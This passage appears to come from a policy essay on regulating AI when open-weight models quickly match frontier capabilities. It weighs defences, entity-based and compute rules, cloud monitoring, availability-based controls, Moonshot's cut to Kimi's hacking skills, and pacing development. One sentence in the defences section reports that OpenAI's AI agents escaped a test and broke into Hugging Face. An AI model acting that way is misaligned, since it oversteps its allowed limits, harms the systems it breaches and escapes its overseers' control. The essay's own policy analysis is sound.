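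The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that many outside teams can look for flaws in an open model, and they think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

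Waiting for a demonstrated harm before regulating makes sense for a closed service, because its developer can change it the next day. Waiting is much riskier for an open-weight model, because attackers already have the weights by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal in its July statement. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He thought banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests before release to settle both questions.

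Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake, so the number of signatures on a statement is poor evidence of who is right. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips if there are many small developers, and that OpenAI signed a defence of distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. It adds that Anthropic's preferred remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks and other critics have warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

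### Moving effort from models to defences

A good defence works whichever model the attacker used, so it remains useful when capabilities spread. Many of the people who can provide such defences work outside AI. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* mentions financial companies that block transactions, security companies that fix software flaws, and sellers of fertiliser and synthetic biology services who control the ingredients of weapons.

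Screening DNA orders, for example, does not depend on whether someone got instructions for making a virus from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. To follow the instructions, that person may need to order pieces of the virus's genetic material from a company that synthesises DNA. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is and refuse the order.

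Goemans and colleagues report that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers with robust screening. This rewards suppliers that screen, but a malicious buyer without a federal grant can buy from one that doesn't. To close that gap, governments would have to require every supplier to screen, including those abroad.

For software, the main choice is between giving selected defenders early access to the best models and giving everyone good defensive tools. The Next Web describes the first as Anthropic's alternative to open weights. Stout prefers the second, arguing that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas open models running locally could check for phishing and review security logs. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has already published the systems that teams built for its AI Cyber Challenge. Early access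 is most useful before attackers have an equally capable model. After that, cheap tools for everyone matter more.

Relying on defences can fail because they can take longer to build than a copy of the model. After seven months, volunteer maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Project Glasswing reported to them, and a vaccine can take years.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have reached a similar conclusion after his company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Altman is usually a leading supporter of faster AI development. If even he doubts that defences can keep up, a government that relies on them may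 also need to slow development.

### Regulating the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as organisations, whichever models they happen to build. A law might apply, for example, to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. (This is the same Dean Ball who later warned that open models discourage investment.)

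Training compute is hard to define. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data or to try techniques that failed. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the second model too. States might answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever accounting kept them under the limit.

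A compute threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A company would find it harder to keep its total spending below a limit than to do the same with the compute used for a single model. A test based on total spending would also cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which escapes most duties in California and New York. And it would let regulators examine activities that aren't tied to any one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

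Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks early. Fast copying does little to undermine that. If new dangers usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, regulators will learn about them there, even if twenty other developers catch up within the year.

But those other developers may never come under the law, because matching an older model costs much less than building it first. Goemans and colleagues warn that rules for companies work poorly for open-weight models and for development shared among many people. They add that licensing could favour established companies, and that firms may treat compliance as a formality. Regulating companies therefore works well for governing the most advanced models, but badly for governing every model that reaches a fixed level of capability.

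### Regulating uses, systems, agents and cloud services

Governments can also regulate how people use a model after it is trained. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing compute thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of even the European threshold, if the model can make many attempts.

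The table compares what each kind of rule can reach once anyone can download an equally capable model.

| What the rule covers | Example | What it can still reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Reporting risks across the whole company | The biggest spenders | Cheap copies and many foreign developers |
| Uses | A ban on fraud | Anyone the police can identify | Harm done before an arrest |
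| Systems | Testing a product that is much more capable than the model inside it | Companies that sell products built on open models | Scaffolds that attackers build for themselves |
| Agents | An identifier for each AI agent | Agents that deal with services requiring one | Agents that break in without asking |
| Cloud services | Checks on customers and suspicious activity | People who rent hardware or use a hosted model | People with their own hardware or a careless host |

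Rules on how people use AI are the least affected by copying, because they apply to the user and not the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. They object to extending this approach because it can burden every hospital or shop that uses AI, including those that pose no serious risk. Punishing people afterward also does little about an attack that kills thousands.

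Rules on AI systems, meaning the products built on models, can cover companies that add a lot to a model's abilities. If a coding assistant is far better at hacking than the model inside it, its seller is in the best position to test it. Most products add little to the abilities of the models they use, so a regulator would have to search a very large number of sellers for the few that add a lot.

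Rules on agents limit what an AI system can do without supervision. They can require it to carry an identifier, for example, or restrict which accounts it can open. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the identifier, but a bank could still refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. Refusing would help against fraud, but it wouldn't stop an agent that gets into the bank's computers through a software flaw.

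Cloud services are probably the most promising place to act, because the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own. Goemans and colleagues write that a provider could verify its customers' identities, scan some requests for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing. A sudden jump in computing might come from someone searching thousands of programs for flaws, but also from a company testing its own software. A provider would therefore do best to combine the signals and inspect a customer's records only when several of them point to misuse.

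Even this would run into privacy law, and an attacker might not use enough computing to stand out. Scanning is also much harder when a customer rents bare machines and runs the model privately. A regulator could require stricter identity checks for customers who do this, but those customers could then rent from a host in another country.

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models. At least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially for 15 of them, but Ansari found none adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains an open-weight model can remove the protections built into it, although a hosting company's own controls may still work. The ratings are one author's judgement, but a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

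Stout would give most of the responsibility to the companies that provide access to models, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. This makes sense for distillation and for customers of hosted models, but when an attacker runs a model on their own server, there is no access provider to monitor its use.

### Ending a control once an equal model is public

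Some restrictions could end automatically once they stop keeping a capability scarce. The foreign availability doctrine and the AI Diffusion Rule both included versions of this idea. Ending restrictions this way would spare companies from losing sales for no gain in security, but the effect would depend heavily on which models officials counted as equivalent.

Suppose the government had restricted Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and had promised to lift the restriction when an open-weight model matched its hacking ability. If officials had required the open model to complete The Last Ones once, Kimi K3 would have met the condition in July. If they had used the rate of complete exploits on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have come close enough to meet it in August. If they had required the open model to complete The Last Ones in most attempts, the restriction would probably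 still apply in December. Officials would have to choose a test before they knew the results, and Anthropic would have an interest in getting them to choose the easiest one.

The rule would also reward some companies for releasing an equal open-weight model. Take the invented developer that earned a 50% margin while its model led and 15% afterwards. Let *D* be its monthly sales at home and *F* the monthly foreign sales that the control prevents. Its monthly profit is:

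With the control: 0.5*D*

After an open release ends the control: 0.15(*D* + *F*)

The developer gains from the release only if 0.15*F* is greater than 0.35*D*, so the blocked foreign sales must be more than about 2.3 times its sales at home. A developer that sells mainly to Americans would prefer to keep both the control and its lead.

A chipmaker or cloud company earns money whichever model customers run, so it might pay for an open-weight release partly to free the closed models for export. A Chinese developer competing for the same foreign customers could instead have an incentive to keep its open model just below the level that would lift export restrictions on its American competitor.

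Counting only foreign releases, as the older doctrine does, would remove the incentive for American companies to publish a model to end a control. It would also ignore American models that foreigners can download. It might be better to count every model but require an independent body to confirm that it matches the controlled one. This would take longer but make a strategic release harder to disguise.

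### Moonshot's limit on its own model

Moonshot applied its own version of an availability rule in October. It aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, as Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

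Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at hacking during post-training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it gave two versions of the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint. Each version had three attempts to build an attack that could run any code on the target.

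The version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% in Moonshot's test and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

On these figures, removing the data reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. That was enough to make the released version worse at this task than DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have outperformed. Moonshot therefore avoided giving attackers a stronger tool than one they could already download, at least as measured by its own private test. An attacker might also be able to restore some of the missing skill with further training.

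A more serious problem is that Moonshot's rule treats an ability offered only through a supervised service as if it were as available as the same ability in a file people can keep. If closed developers then excuse their own releases by pointing to open models, each side makes the other's next release easier to justify. New York's law avoids this by barring developers from citing another AI model to show that their own adds no risk.

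### Trading open releases for antitrust protection

Leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, including against distillation. Just Security explains that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes making open releases predictable by granting antitrust protection only to developers that agree to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

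The think tank is mainly concerned that developers around the world are building on Chinese models. These made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The think tank argues that developers can't plan around American open releases because those releases are voluntary and irregular.

A schedule could also help defenders. If a hospital knew that a model with certain hacking skills would become public in March, it could plan to replace its least secure systems by February. But another developer could unexpectedly release a similar model before then.

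The difficulty is finding models that can compete with Chinese ones, are safe enough to publish, and don't reveal too much about how the developer builds its newer models. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but accepts that the range is narrow. For coding, it may be very narrow, since Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability even after the company removed the security data. Evaluators might have to either reject an American model for an ability that a Chinese one already makes freely available, or approve it for that reason, which is the same excuse Moonshot used.

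The exchange also has a drawback. If security cooperation between developers protects the public, the government has a reason to allow it even for companies that refuse to publish their weights.

### Controlling a capability before anyone can copy it

The argument for tighter control starts from the fact that a government can't undo a dangerous open-weight release, whereas if it delays a harmless model, it loses only a few months of the model's benefits. If other developers can copy a model quickly, regulators may need to examine even the first closed version before anyone else learns how to build it.

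One option is to test open-weight models before release. Tech Policy Press argues that whatever justifies the US government's review of closed models also justifies reviewing open ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes, so a common objection is that testing those safeguards is pointless. Testers can meet this objection by removing the safeguards first, as an attacker would, and basing the decision on what the model can then do.

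A review in one country can't stop a release in another, so testing would need China's cooperation. Amodei thinks that may be possible for biological weapons. There is also a small sign of common interest on hacking: in October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. The proposal's effect would depend on whether Chinese officials treat publishing a model's weights as an export.

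Banning a model after its release looks much less promising. Stout points out that putting a Chinese company on the US Entity List restricts what Americans can export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. American export rules generally don't cover freely published software. An emergency order against a free model file could also fail in court, because the law exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption to block parts of President Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

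Limits on chips act earlier, when a developer is still training the model. Amodei wants them mainly to stop authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage, and expects only an indirect effect on misuse. Stout doubts that they can do more than cause delay. He cites a study which found that a 2007 American export rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods at first, but also led the affected companies to spend more on research and file more patents. Toner argues that chip limits are better suited to slowing progress at the frontier than to stopping the spread of a given level of capability.

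The most restrictive option is not to build the capability yet. On July 28, staff at the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

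OpenAI supported both this statement and the letter defending open weights. The two positions are compatible because a government can let people share existing models while it slows the creation of more dangerous ones.

The signatories were worried about AI systems automating AI research. Fast copying is another reason to slow the leading developers, because followers would then have less to copy. Followers would still make some progress through their own research.

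The main problem with slowing down alone is that followers keep advancing. If they are six months behind and maintain their present speed, they will overtake a leader that stops for a year. A short lead makes early control more attractive but harder for one country to attempt. An agreement would have to include every developer close to the frontier, and each country would need a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

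### Duties that could stay the same

Large developers' duties to report serious incidents, publish risk assessments and protect employees who disclose dangers would remain useful under any of these policies, as would criminal law. Goemans and colleagues add that product liability, negligence, data protection and industry-specific laws often already apply to companies that build products on AI models. None of these laws depends on the model being rare.

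Incident reporting requirements could stay unchanged, but regulators would learn less from them as more people ran models privately. The developer of a closed model can see how customers use it, while the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that someone used it in an attack. Governments would need more reports from hosting companies and victims.
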